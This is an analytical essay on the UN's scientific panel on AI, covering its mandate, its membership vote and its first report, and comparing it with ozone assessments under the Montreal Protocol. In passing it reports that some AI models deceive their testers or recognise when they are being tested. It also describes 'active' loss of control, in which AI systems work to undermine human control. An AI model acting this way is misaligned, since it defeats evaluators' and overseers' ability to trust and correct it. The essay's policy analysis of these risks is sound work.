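
### From an "IPCC for AI" to a UN resolution

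The idea of such a panel spread in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when Suleyman and colleagues proposed their panel on AI safety and Mulgan and colleagues proposed their global observatory.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, launched a High-Level Advisory Body on AI the same year. Its recommendations included an international scientific panel, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. Governments promised to create one in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024 and then spent eleven months negotiating the details. The General Assembly adopted the result, resolution 79/325, without a vote on 26 August 2025.

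### What the resolution allows

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, so they do not represent their governments or employers. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

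The panel must publish one report a year and may also publish shorter thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary. Its reports, like the IPCC's, must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel presents each annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other groups that the same resolution created.

The resolution excludes military uses of AI from the panel's scope. States have needed the cooperation of soldiers, among others, so a panel that can't study armies will miss part of any loss of human influence. The panel's task is also to synthesise and analyse *existing* research, so others would have to run the surveys and experiments needed to measure that influence.

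The panel may not last. The General Assembly will review it in the session that starts in September 2027, well before the first members' terms end in February 2029, and can then decide whether to continue it. To follow a change over decades, the panel would have to survive many such reviews.

### The vote on the members

Guterres chose the 40 names from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

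According to the UN's summary of the meeting, the American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The panel has no power to regulate, but a government that expects shared findings to lead to shared rules has a reason to object early. Two Americans still sit on the panel, just as American scientists still write for the IPCC.

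Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said helped manage a leading state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

### Faster than the IPCC, with less checking

| | UN AI Panel | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 experts whom the General Assembly appoints | 195 governments and hundreds of volunteer authors |
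| Who approves the text | The panel itself | Governments, line by line for the summary |
| Time between reports | One year | Five to nine years |
| Time to produce a report | About three months for the first | Almost four years for the 2021 volume on physical science |
| Outside review | Wider consultation to follow the first report | Three rounds, with 78,007 comments on the 2021 volume |
| Rules of procedure | The resolution does not say who sets them | Governments set them together |

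These differences came out of a hard negotiation. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, describes it in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations in June 2026. The developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel through which they could give it administrative guidance. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague resolution.

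Oweke argues that a scientific panel loses credibility if governments are too involved and relevance if they are not involved at all. The IPCC currently suffers from too much involvement, since its members can't agree on a timetable. No government can hold up the UN AI Panel's reports in that way, which is probably better for a subject with so little settled data.

Governments never approved the panel's report, so its findings do not have any government's endorsement. This will make the report easier for governments to set aside than an IPCC report, and some have distanced themselves even from an IPCC report whose summary they had approved. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technologies, took a different view when the panel's report came out, describing the realities it documents as "impossible to set aside", according to a UN press release.

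The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* offered a compromise in which an expert committee would write the reports and a separate advisory council would approve the committee's members. The initiative's May 2025 version, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input*, also allowed the council to review the annual report, which would have given the findings some political backing.

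The first report shows signs of haste. Its summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the chapter on the economy gives roughly 60 per cent, compares 2018 with 1940, and limits the figure to the United States. Outside reviewers often catch small slips like this. The report also has no confidence scale like the IPCC's, so readers can't easily tell its firm findings from its tentative ones.

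It also stretches the rule against prescribing policy. It calls moving from moderating content to regulating the design of systems "the most urgent governance shift required", and states that companies need legal incentives to build safer products. An IPCC approval session would probably have removed both passages.

### Employers and donors

Governments found it easier to agree that the panel should be independent of technology companies. Oweke counts four members, a tenth of the panel, who work mainly for large American technology firms, and doubts that the panel can be fully protected from the industry's influence. The Oxford initiative had wanted experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The resolution instead requires members to disclose conflicts of interest when nominated and throughout their terms.

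There is a case for including the four industry members, because people who build the largest models know things that outsiders don't, and four members can't outvote the other thirty-six. But gradual disempowerment is an awkward subject for them, because their employers make money by selling systems that take over human work.

The panel's funding has drawn criticism too. Its donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* objects that the panel names its donors but not the amounts they gave, and that naming donors does not manage their influence. In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed the AI companies the panel assesses.

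A tie to a donor is not evidence that anyone softened a finding, and the report is critical of AI companies, warning that assurance about the safety of their most advanced models depends largely on the developers' goodwill. Still, readers can judge such ties better if they know how the panel decides what to include, which is a good reason to publish the procedures that Britain asked for.

### The evidence dilemma

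The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it is heading
- its uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Its central warning is that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. Policymakers therefore face an *evidence dilemma*. If they act now, they must rely on weak evidence, but if they wait for clear evidence, it may be too late.

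According to the panel, evidence lags for several reasons. Developers know far more about their systems than governments do. Models may have memorised test answers, or score too highly for a test to distinguish between them. Some can deceive their testers or recognise that they are being tested. The panel describes three responses: more realistic tests, methods for examining models' inner workings, and monitoring after release. It calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

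Most of these responses measure AI systems, but gradual disempowerment is a change in institutions. Even a perfect test of a model would not show whether a parliament still responds to its voters. Monitoring after release comes closest to measuring this change, because anonymised records of how people use AI could show which decisions they hand over to it. However, the panel notes that companies have no common standard for analysing such records.

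The dilemma also works differently when the harm is slow. Suppose that people's influence over welfare decisions starts at 0.60, where 1 would mean that outcomes fully follow their wishes, and falls by 0.02 a year. An annual survey measures it with a standard error of 0.03, so the first year's fall is smaller than the survey's own uncertainty. Researchers can fit a straight line through the results of *n* annual surveys. The standard error of the yearly change is then:

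*0.03 × √(12 ÷ (n³ − n))*

With three surveys, the standard error of the yearly decline is 0.021, about as large as the decline itself. With five, it is 0.009, so the decline is more than twice its standard error, a common test for a real trend. By then, four years have passed since the first survey and influence has fallen to 0.52. If researchers then take a year to publish, the panel a year to report and a parliament two years to pass a law, influence will have fallen to 0.44 by the time it passes.

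The panel controls one of those eight years. It could save a few months by reporting faster, but much more time by persuading governments to start the surveys before anyone is sure they are needed.

### "Not the cumulative trajectory"

The term "gradual disempowerment" does not appear in the *Preliminary Report*. Nor does any measure of human influence that the panel plans to repeat. Much of the mechanism is there, but in separate places:

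| Part of the mechanism | What the *Preliminary Report* says about it |
|---|---|
| States stop depending on workers' taxes | A shift of income from labour to capital may strain the finances of countries that tax labour |
| A few firms gain power | A handful of companies develop the most advanced AI, which raises concerns about accountability and their hold over regulators |
| Public debate weakens | AI-generated content erodes people's shared ability to tell truth from falsehood |
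| Oversight becomes a formality | Nobody has yet turned human oversight of AI into a requirement that can be measured |
| People lose skills | Letting AI replace mental effort can undermine critical thinking |

The report does not examine how these problems might worsen one another. It cites an economic scenario in which labour's share of income falls from about 60 per cent towards zero once machines do more than about 80 per cent of tasks. It discusses the effect on income tax, but not on the political leverage of people whose work and taxes the state would no longer need. The British government's analysis of chronic risks has the same gap.

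The panel pays more attention to *countries* losing influence. It warns that countries relying on foreign models and data centres may gain access to AI but lose practical control over it, and suggests that a global fund proposed by Guterres may help. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* replies that a country can build its own data centres and still depend on foreign chips, cloud services and models. Dependence on foreign suppliers is a serious problem, but ending it would not prevent gradual disempowerment, because a government could still stop answering to its citizens.

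Section 4.1 of the report lists subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions, the last of which is AI's effect on individuals and society. Evidence about human autonomy is "still emerging", and scientists don't understand well how individual people's use of AI adds up to changes in civic participation or social cohesion. Existing studies provide snapshots, "but not the cumulative trajectory".

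This is the most important passage in the report for gradual disempowerment. In effect, the panel concedes that a slow loss of human influence could be under way and that it might be unable to tell. The study of Claude conversations by Sharma and colleagues is one such snapshot, since its main sample covers a single week. Duinker and Greig had made much the same complaint about environmental studies of single projects.

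Research cited elsewhere in the report gives an idea of what a trajectory might look like. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something other than AI may explain part of the fall, and it covers only one skill over a few months. A panel would need similar comparisons for courts, ministries and newsrooms over many years.

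The panel's planned briefs would not fill the gap. They cover the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI governance, and may also cover the use of AI in space, quantum technology, legal and judicial systems, and financial markets. The brief on legal systems might come closest, because AI's role in the courts is one of the indicators of gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and co-authors propose. The list is open, however, and the panel is willing to take on tasks that UN member states set, so a government worried about gradual disempowerment could ask for a brief on it.

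### An older assessment with the same chair

Another international group assessed AI before the UN AI Panel did. Governments at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England backed what became the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs. An interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), drew on 75 experts, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The experts had full discretion over its content.

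The International AI Safety Report covers less ground than the UN's report because it deals only with general-purpose AI and mainly with risks. But its January 2025 edition came closer to describing gradual disempowerment. It distinguished *active* loss of control, in which AI systems work to undermine human control, from *passive* loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight because they trust the systems or can't follow their decisions. A parliament that passes AI-drafted bills without reading them would be an example of passive loss.

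The 2026 edition's section on human autonomy describes early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and make people accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. These are again effects on individuals, so this report also leaves open how far they change what governments and firms do.

The two assessments are less independent of each other than they look. The UN's panel cites the International AI Safety Report repeatedly, including for the evidence dilemma, and Bengio has a leading role in both. Agreement between them should count for less than agreement between groups that worked separately.

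### Do incidents crowd out slow change?

In September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, releasing an unedited version as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief covered an incident that summer involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. This was not among the subjects the panel had listed in July, so it can evidently change its plans and respond within months. It did not seek permission, because its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

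The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Gradual disempowerment can occur without this. The insurer that replaced its claims handlers might be able to switch off its AI system at any time, even if competition keeps it from doing so. If every firm in the country were in the same position, a panel using this definition would find no loss of control.

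A slow decline is never the most urgent subject in any given month, so a panel that chooses its subjects by urgency will keep postponing it. The panel's 40 members also have other jobs, so working on incidents leaves them less time to combine years of data about public institutions.

On the other hand, a panel that said nothing about the biggest AI story of the summer might have lost the attention it will need later. Incidents can also reveal slow changes, for example if an inquiry finds that staff had stopped checking a system's work years earlier. One brief is too little evidence of a pattern, but the panel could easily guard against the risk. It could reserve a chapter in every annual report for long-term changes in human influence, and report on the same indicators each year even when they had barely changed.

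### Who acts when AI acts?

A different objection concerns the report's definition of AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, compares this with earlier official definitions. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described systems that pursue "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision dropped "human-defined" but still mentioned objectives. The EU's AI Act of 2024 describes a system "designed to operate" with some autonomy, which implies a designer. The UN panel's definition mentions neither objectives nor design.

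Salvaggio argues that a definition that leaves out people makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, and that governments may copy that definition into their policies. He also blames Bengio's concern with existential risk for drawing attention to what AI might do and away from the companies that build it.

The criticism of the definition is fair, but the report as a whole is open about the companies' role. It states that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and the release of new models. It also traces harm from manipulative content mainly to design and deployment decisions, as Salvaggio acknowledges. The argument about Bengio is weaker, because someone can worry about what AI systems might do and still hold their makers responsible.

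The wording matters more for gradual disempowerment than for most other risks. AI would gain influence largely because managers and officials handed over decisions, one contract at a time. A sentence such as "AI took over welfare decisions" leaves out the minister who approved the contract and could cancel it.

### What has followed so far

The report came out five days before the first Global Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026, so delegates had little time to study it. Under the resolution, the co-chairs of each Dialogue write a summary, and the meeting adopts no binding decisions. The next annual report is due in time for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The co-chairs of that meeting must also consult governments on shared priorities for governing AI, which will feed into the General Assembly's review of the Global Digital Compact.

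On 23 November 2026 Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. The panel's work may have strengthened his case, but he might well have made the same call without it. The incident that summer had alarmed many governments, and he had been pressing for international governance of AI since at least 2023.

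Five months is too short for a first report to change many laws. But more time won't fix the weakness in the resolution, which gives nobody a duty to respond. It "encourages" UN agencies to consider the panel's contributions and makes no request of the governments that receive the findings.

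## The ozone record: what assessments did before and after the Montreal Protocol

For over a decade, governments were as free to ignore scientific assessments of the ozone layer as they now are to ignore the UN AI Panel. That changed in 1987 with the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limits the chemicals that destroy ozone and requires governments to consult expert panels before they review those limits. People who believe in scientific assessment usually cite this case. It is a good test of the premise that findings from a body without power change what those with power do, because we can compare assessments of the same problem with and without a treaty that used them.

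### How CFCs destroy ozone

The ozone layer, high in the stratosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what would happen to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. Each atom then goes through a cycle:

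*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule. The second frees the chlorine atom to react again, and one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before other reactions bind it in a less reactive compound. CFCs last in the atmosphere for 50 to 100 years or more, so the damage would continue long after emissions stopped. When Molina and Rowland published, no one had observed any loss of ozone.

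### Ten years of assessments without a treaty

A US federal task force called CFCs a legitimate cause for concern in 1975. In September 1976, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that emissions at the then-current rate would eventually destroy about 7 per cent of the ozone layer, though the figure could be anywhere from 2 to 20 per cent. It thought the government could wait up to two years for better measurements before deciding on rules. A month later, the Food and Drug Administration announced that it would act against spray cans anyway.

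The resulting ban covered nearly all CFC spray cans from late 1978 and ended about half of American CFC use. Sales had already fallen sharply because shoppers had switched to pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. Canada, Sweden and Norway brought in similar bans.

The academy kept revising its estimate, mostly because laboratories had remeasured the speed of important reactions. American policy did not follow the revisions:

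| Year | Estimated eventual loss of ozone | What the US government did next |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% | Banned most CFC spray cans |
| 1979 | About 16% | Proposed a limit on other uses in 1980, then shelved it |
| 1982 | 5–9% | Nothing new |
| 1984 | 2–4% | Pressed for deep international cuts from late 1986 |

The assessments did not drive policy. The highest of the four estimates, in 1979, led to a proposal that was abandoned, and the push for a treaty came after the lowest.

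European governments had their own experts, and with several national assessments available, each government could cite the one that suited it. A 1979 British government report used model results similar to the academy's but stressed how uncertain the models were, and Britain, which had a large CFC industry, saw no need to hurry. In 1980 the European Community agreed to cut CFC use in spray cans by 30 per cent from its 1976 level and to build no new production capacity. Neither measure required much change, because spray-can use had already fallen and factories had spare capacity.

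By the mid-1980s, growing demand for refrigeration, foam and solvents had brought world CFC production back to about its 1974 level. The assessments may have encouraged delay, since the falling estimates of ozone loss in the early 1980s gave governments a respectable reason to wait. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had wound down its search for substitutes around 1980.

### A treaty before the proof

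In the mid-1980s Robert Watson of NASA organised a joint assessment to replace the competing national ones. About 150 scientists worked on it, with backing from American agencies, two UN bodies, the European Commission and a West German ministry. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* reported that the amounts of the two main CFCs in the air had nearly doubled in ten years, and that continued growth in emissions could lead to large losses of ozone. This was less alarming than the academy's 1979 report, but negotiators on all sides now had to argue from the same document.

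Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, committing themselves to research and cooperation but not to cuts in CFCs. Two months later, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey published readings from Halley Bay in Antarctica showing that October ozone overhead had fallen from around 300 Dobson units, the standard measure, to around 200. Nobody had predicted this. The models left out how reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds turn chlorine into a form that destroys ozone quickly in spring. British scientists had measured ozone at Halley Bay since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging it, and without those earlier readings they would have had no baseline.

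A second alarming claim came from satellite data that seemed to show large losses worldwide. According to Edward Parson's *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), scientists resolved both claims only in the year after governments adopted the Montreal Protocol. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that he took on the job in 1985 to regulate chemicals that scientists "suspected" of depleting ozone.

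The United States had something close to a risk owner. A 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the stratosphere and endanger people. The agency did little with this power at first. In 1984 the Natural Resources Defense Council, a campaign group, sued to make it act, and the settlement committed the agency to decide on further rules by 1987. American officials therefore had a deadline at home while they negotiated abroad, and American manufacturers risked being bound by rules that their foreign competitors would not have to follow.

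Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrialised countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989 and to halve it by 1998. They also agreed to freeze their use of halons, which are gases containing bromine that are used to fight fires. Developing countries had ten more years to comply.

### March 1988

While delegates were finishing the treaty, scientists were flying research aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole. They found that ozone fell steeply wherever chlorine monoxide (ClO) rose, and announced the result two weeks after the signing. This was strong evidence that chlorine was causing the hole.

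NASA and other agencies brought together more than 100 scientists in the Ozone Trends Panel, which reported on 15 March 1988. The panel attributed the Antarctic ozone hole mainly to human-made chlorine. Its reanalysis of ground-station readings also found that ozone over the northern middle latitudes, where most people in rich countries live, had fallen by 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986. The satellite-based claim of ozone loss was exaggerated because the instrument had degraded in orbit.

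On 4 March, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts in CFCs. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's announcement, the company said it would stop making CFCs. One of its scientists, Mack McFarland, had worked on the panel, so its managers could hear the findings from someone they trusted. DuPont had also promised in a 1975 advertisement to stop production if reputable evidence showed a hazard to health, which made the findings hard to dismiss.

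This is the clearest case in the ozone record of a finding changing what a powerful organisation did. But the treaty gave DuPont other reasons to act, because the company already faced a 50 per cent cut in CFCs, which would raise their price and create a market for substitutes. Had the same report appeared in 1980, the company's scientists might have accepted it while its managers still waited for competitors to act first.

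### From a report to a binding cut

Article 6 of the Protocol requires the parties to review their control measures at least every four years, starting in 1990, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report. The parties endorsed the panels at their first meeting in 1989, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. There were originally four panels, but the technical and economic panels later merged.

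A review can lead directly to a tighter limit through the *adjustment* procedure. A government proposes a change at least six months before a meeting, and the parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, provided that majority includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the other countries voting. The new limit usually takes effect six months after formal notification and binds every party without ratification, even those that voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an *amendment*, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

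The first science panel found in 1989 that the Protocol's cuts were much too small. The atmosphere then contained about 3 parts per billion of chlorine, and the panel expected this at least to double during the following century even if every country complied. The reason is arithmetic. Suppose the atmosphere holds 10,000 units of a CFC that lasts about 100 years, so it loses roughly 1 per cent, or 100 units, a year. With emissions of 450 units, the total grows by 350 a year. Halving emissions to 225 still leaves annual growth of 125, and the total keeps rising towards:

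*225 units a year × 100 years = 22,500 units*

That is more than double the starting amount. Emissions would have to fall by 78 per cent just to hold the total steady. These round numbers are close to those for CFC-12, a common refrigerant, in the late 1980s.

Officials then turned the findings into proposals. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989), dated July, combined the four panels' results and set out options, from keeping the existing Protocol to phasing out CFCs. A working group of governments met in Nairobi from 28 August to 5 September. Its instructions, in UNEP's *Final Report* (1989), were to review the panels' work and prepare any adjustments or amendments it called for. The parties tightened the treaty in London in June 1990 and again in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table gives the dates for industrialised countries:

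| Meeting | CFCs | Halons | Other chemicals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Halve by 1998 | Freeze from 1992 | None |
| London, 1990 | End by 2000 | End by 2000 | End carbon tetrachloride by 2000 and methyl chloroform by 2005 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End by 1996 | End by 1994 | End both of these by 1996; freeze methyl bromide; phase out HCFCs by 2030 |

The adjustment procedure also allowed some of the controls agreed in London to take effect sooner. The tighter limits on CFCs and halons, adopted as adjustments, became binding in March 1991. The amendment covering carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform came into force only in August 1992, and only for countries that had ratified it.

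The panels don't deserve credit for everything in the table. In March 1989 European ministers agreed to end CFCs by 2000, and President George H. W. Bush endorsed the goal the next day. More than 80 countries supported it in Helsinki that May, before the panels' findings reached the Nairobi working group. In February 1992 Bush again moved early, after NASA scientists had measured high levels of chlorine monoxide over the far north. The scientific findings that politicians were reacting to came mostly from the Ozone Trends Panel and the research flights. The formal panels added a list of the other chemicals that needed controls and a judgement of how soon industry could do without each one.

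The science panel also has more freedom than the IPCC. NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency, published a timetable for the 2026 assessment in which scientists settle the executive summary at a meeting in Geneva. Governments do not approve it line by line. They can leave the wording to the scientists because they will negotiate the limits themselves a few months later.

### The technology panel

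The science panel could tell governments how much chlorine the atmosphere would contain under each option, but not whether hospitals, computer factories and food shops could manage without CFCs. Manufacturers knew most about that, and they had an interest in calling a fast phase-out impossible.

Parson describes how the technology panel got round this in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Its organisers worked somewhat hastily in late 1988, chose their own participants and wrote their reports with little political oversight. Parson thinks this independence made the panel much more effective. The organisers decided that private firms had most of the expertise they needed, so they recruited engineers from companies that used CFCs as well as companies that made them. A refrigerator company, for example, needed its refrigerators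 to work but had no particular attachment to CFC-12. Engineers from rival firms could also challenge anyone who said that a task was impossible without CFCs.

In 1989 the panel concluded that the world could cut its use of the five CFCs by at least 95 per cent by 2000. In its 1991 report, the panel found that industrialised countries could end nearly all use of the controlled chemicals between 1995 and 1997. The Copenhagen deadline of 1996 falls within that range.

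The panel's members also helped make its forecasts come true by taking what they learned back to their companies. Soon after the treaty, large electronics firms formed an industry cooperative to share alternatives to CFC solvents. According to GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, some discovered that they could make circuit boards without cleaning off the solder residue, which meant they didn't need the solvent.

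A similar panel for gradual disempowerment would ask how a welfare office or an insurer can use AI and still let people change its decisions. It would need staff from offices that had tried this, including some that had taken work back from an AI system. The UN AI Panel reviews published research and has no such group.

The technology panel did much less well with methyl bromide, a fumigant farmers use to kill soil pests. Industrialised countries were due to stop using it by 2005, except where they could show a critical need. The panel evaluates these requests every year, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* explains, but the parties decide. For 2005 they allowed the United States, whose strawberry and tomato growers had lobbied hard, about 35 per cent of its 1991 consumption. American exemptions shrank slowly over the next decade. The treaty and its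 panels were the same as for CFCs, so a good procedure for using assessments was not enough to overcome a determined industry.

### What moved governments

The political scientist Peter Haas credits the Montreal Protocol to a network of experts who agreed on the science and on the need for controls. Some worked inside the EPA, the State Department and the UN Environment Programme, where they could shape policy. His account explains why the United States and UNEP pushed for a treaty before there was proof. It explains less well why the treaty came when it did, because many of the same scientists had been giving warnings since the 1970s, when governments wouldn't negotiate cuts.

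Benedick gives more weight to diplomacy. The American delegation pressed for an eventual cut of about 95 per cent, Congress threatened trade restrictions against countries that refused, and UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, brought small groups of delegates together to bargain in private. American support was not inevitable. In 1987 newspapers reported that the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, favoured hats and sunglasses over regulation, and the ridicule that followed helped the treaty's supporters. As chief negotiator, Benedick has an obvious reason to think negotiation mattered, but the final terms do look like a bargain. The 50 per cent cut was a compromise between the American demand and the European Community's preference for little more than a freeze, and no scientist had calculated that it was the right figure.

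Parson thinks the early national assessments had almost no effect on policy. He gives more credit to the 1985 assessment, for ending the competition between national reports, and the most credit to the technology panel after 1989. The American record fits his view of the early period, with the partial exception of the spray-can ban, which regulators announced after the academy had told them they could wait.

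The ozone hole is the hardest factor to weigh. Benedick maintained that it had little influence on the talks because nobody yet knew its cause, and delegates did avoid relying on it. But they had all seen the satellite images, and a government would have found it awkward to walk out while a hole the size of a continent opened every spring. The hole certainly mattered in 1988, once scientists had linked it to chlorine.

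These explanations mostly apply to different steps. Experts and a lawsuit brought the United States into negotiations, diplomacy produced the 50 per cent cut, the ozone hole and the Ozone Trends Panel persuaded governments that the cut was too small, and the technology panel showed how quickly they could cut further. Assessment alone had achieved little beyond limits on spray cans. But the evidence, the treaty and the available substitutes all changed between 1985 and 1990, so comparing the years before and after can't show how much assessment would have achieved with a treaty but no ozone hole.

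Many people who praise the assessments also helped run them. A talk abstract, AAAS's *The Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion and Its Impacts on Environmental Policy*, states that the assessments motivated the treaty's strengthening. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, divide the credit among scientists, boycotting consumers, policymakers and engineers. Their account is more convincing because Stephen Andersen led the technology panel for many years and could have claimed more credit for it.

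### A world without the treaty

Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) used a climate and chemistry model to estimate what would have happened if nobody had regulated CFCs and production had grown by 3 per cent a year. In their simulation, the world loses 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. Paul Young and colleagues (2021) added the effect on plants. Stronger ultraviolet light would have stunted them, leaving more carbon dioxide in the air and warming the planet by 0.5 to 1.0°C by the end of the century, on top of the direct warming from the CFCs.

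Growth of 3 per cent a year makes production in 2065 ten times what it was in 1987. People would surely have acted before then, as skin cancers multiplied and crops failed. The simulations show how serious the danger was, but they overstate what the treaty achieved compared with a late and chaotic response. Popular accounts overstate it more. The atmospheric scientist Laura Revell, in Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), said that emitting at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire layer by mid-century. The academy's estimates of the loss at a constant rate of emissions were between 2 and 16 per cent, and even in Newman's simulation, which assumes steady growth, a third of the ozone remains in 2065.

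These results compare outcomes with and without the treaty but leave open what caused it, so none of them measures the effect of assessment. Harry Slaper and colleagues (1996) came closer by comparing successive versions of the treaty. They projected that skin cancer rates in the United States and north-western Europe would quadruple by 2100 without controls, double under the original 1987 cuts, and peak at about 10 per cent above normal around 2060 under the Copenhagen limits.

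| Result | What the researchers compared | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| 67% of ozone lost by 2065 | No controls with the treaty | The treaty, at most |
| 0.5–1.0°C of extra warming | No controls with the treaty | The treaty, at most |
| Skin cancer doubles, or rises by 10% | The 1987 cuts with the Copenhagen limits | The tightening after 1987 |

The last row gives a rough upper limit on what the panels contributed after 1987. Their true share is smaller, because politicians had already promised to end CFCs, but it could still be large. A 10 per cent rise in cancers instead of a doubling means a great many fewer cases, so even a tenth of the credit would justify the cost of the panels many times over.

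### CFC-11 and the gaps in the monitoring

By 2010 every country was supposed to have stopped making CFCs, apart from small exemptions. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling only half as fast as it had before 2012. The simplest explanation was that emissions had risen by about a quarter because someone was making the gas illegally.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used wind patterns and measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories, shut down illegal production and prosecuted offenders. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, returning to near their earlier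 level. Because the episode ended quickly, it probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

Scientists detected the violation by measuring the air rather than relying on countries' reports, but they could show only that emissions were too high. The treaty made those emissions illegal, other governments could demand an explanation, and the Chinese state had inspectors to send. A panel on gradual disempowerment would also need evidence that doesn't come from the ministries and firms it assesses. But if it found a sharp loss of human influence in one country's courts, that country would not have broken any agreed limit.

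The monitoring still has gaps. Rigby and colleagues could not locate the rest of the CFC-11 increase because few stations cover other parts of the world. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the parties discussed new stations, particularly in the global South, but did not agree on a decision, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. The panels also told the parties that the air contains more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty now covers, than countries' reported emissions can explain. The parties encouraged governments to share data voluntarily and asked the science panel for more analysis.

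The treaty has phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the 2022 assessment projected a return to 1980 ozone levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if governments kept to their policies. The size of the hole in a single year is weak evidence about this trend. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years because of unusual weather, but NOAA (2026) still expects recovery later this century. The full report of the newest assessment is due at the end of 2026, after its executive summary, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

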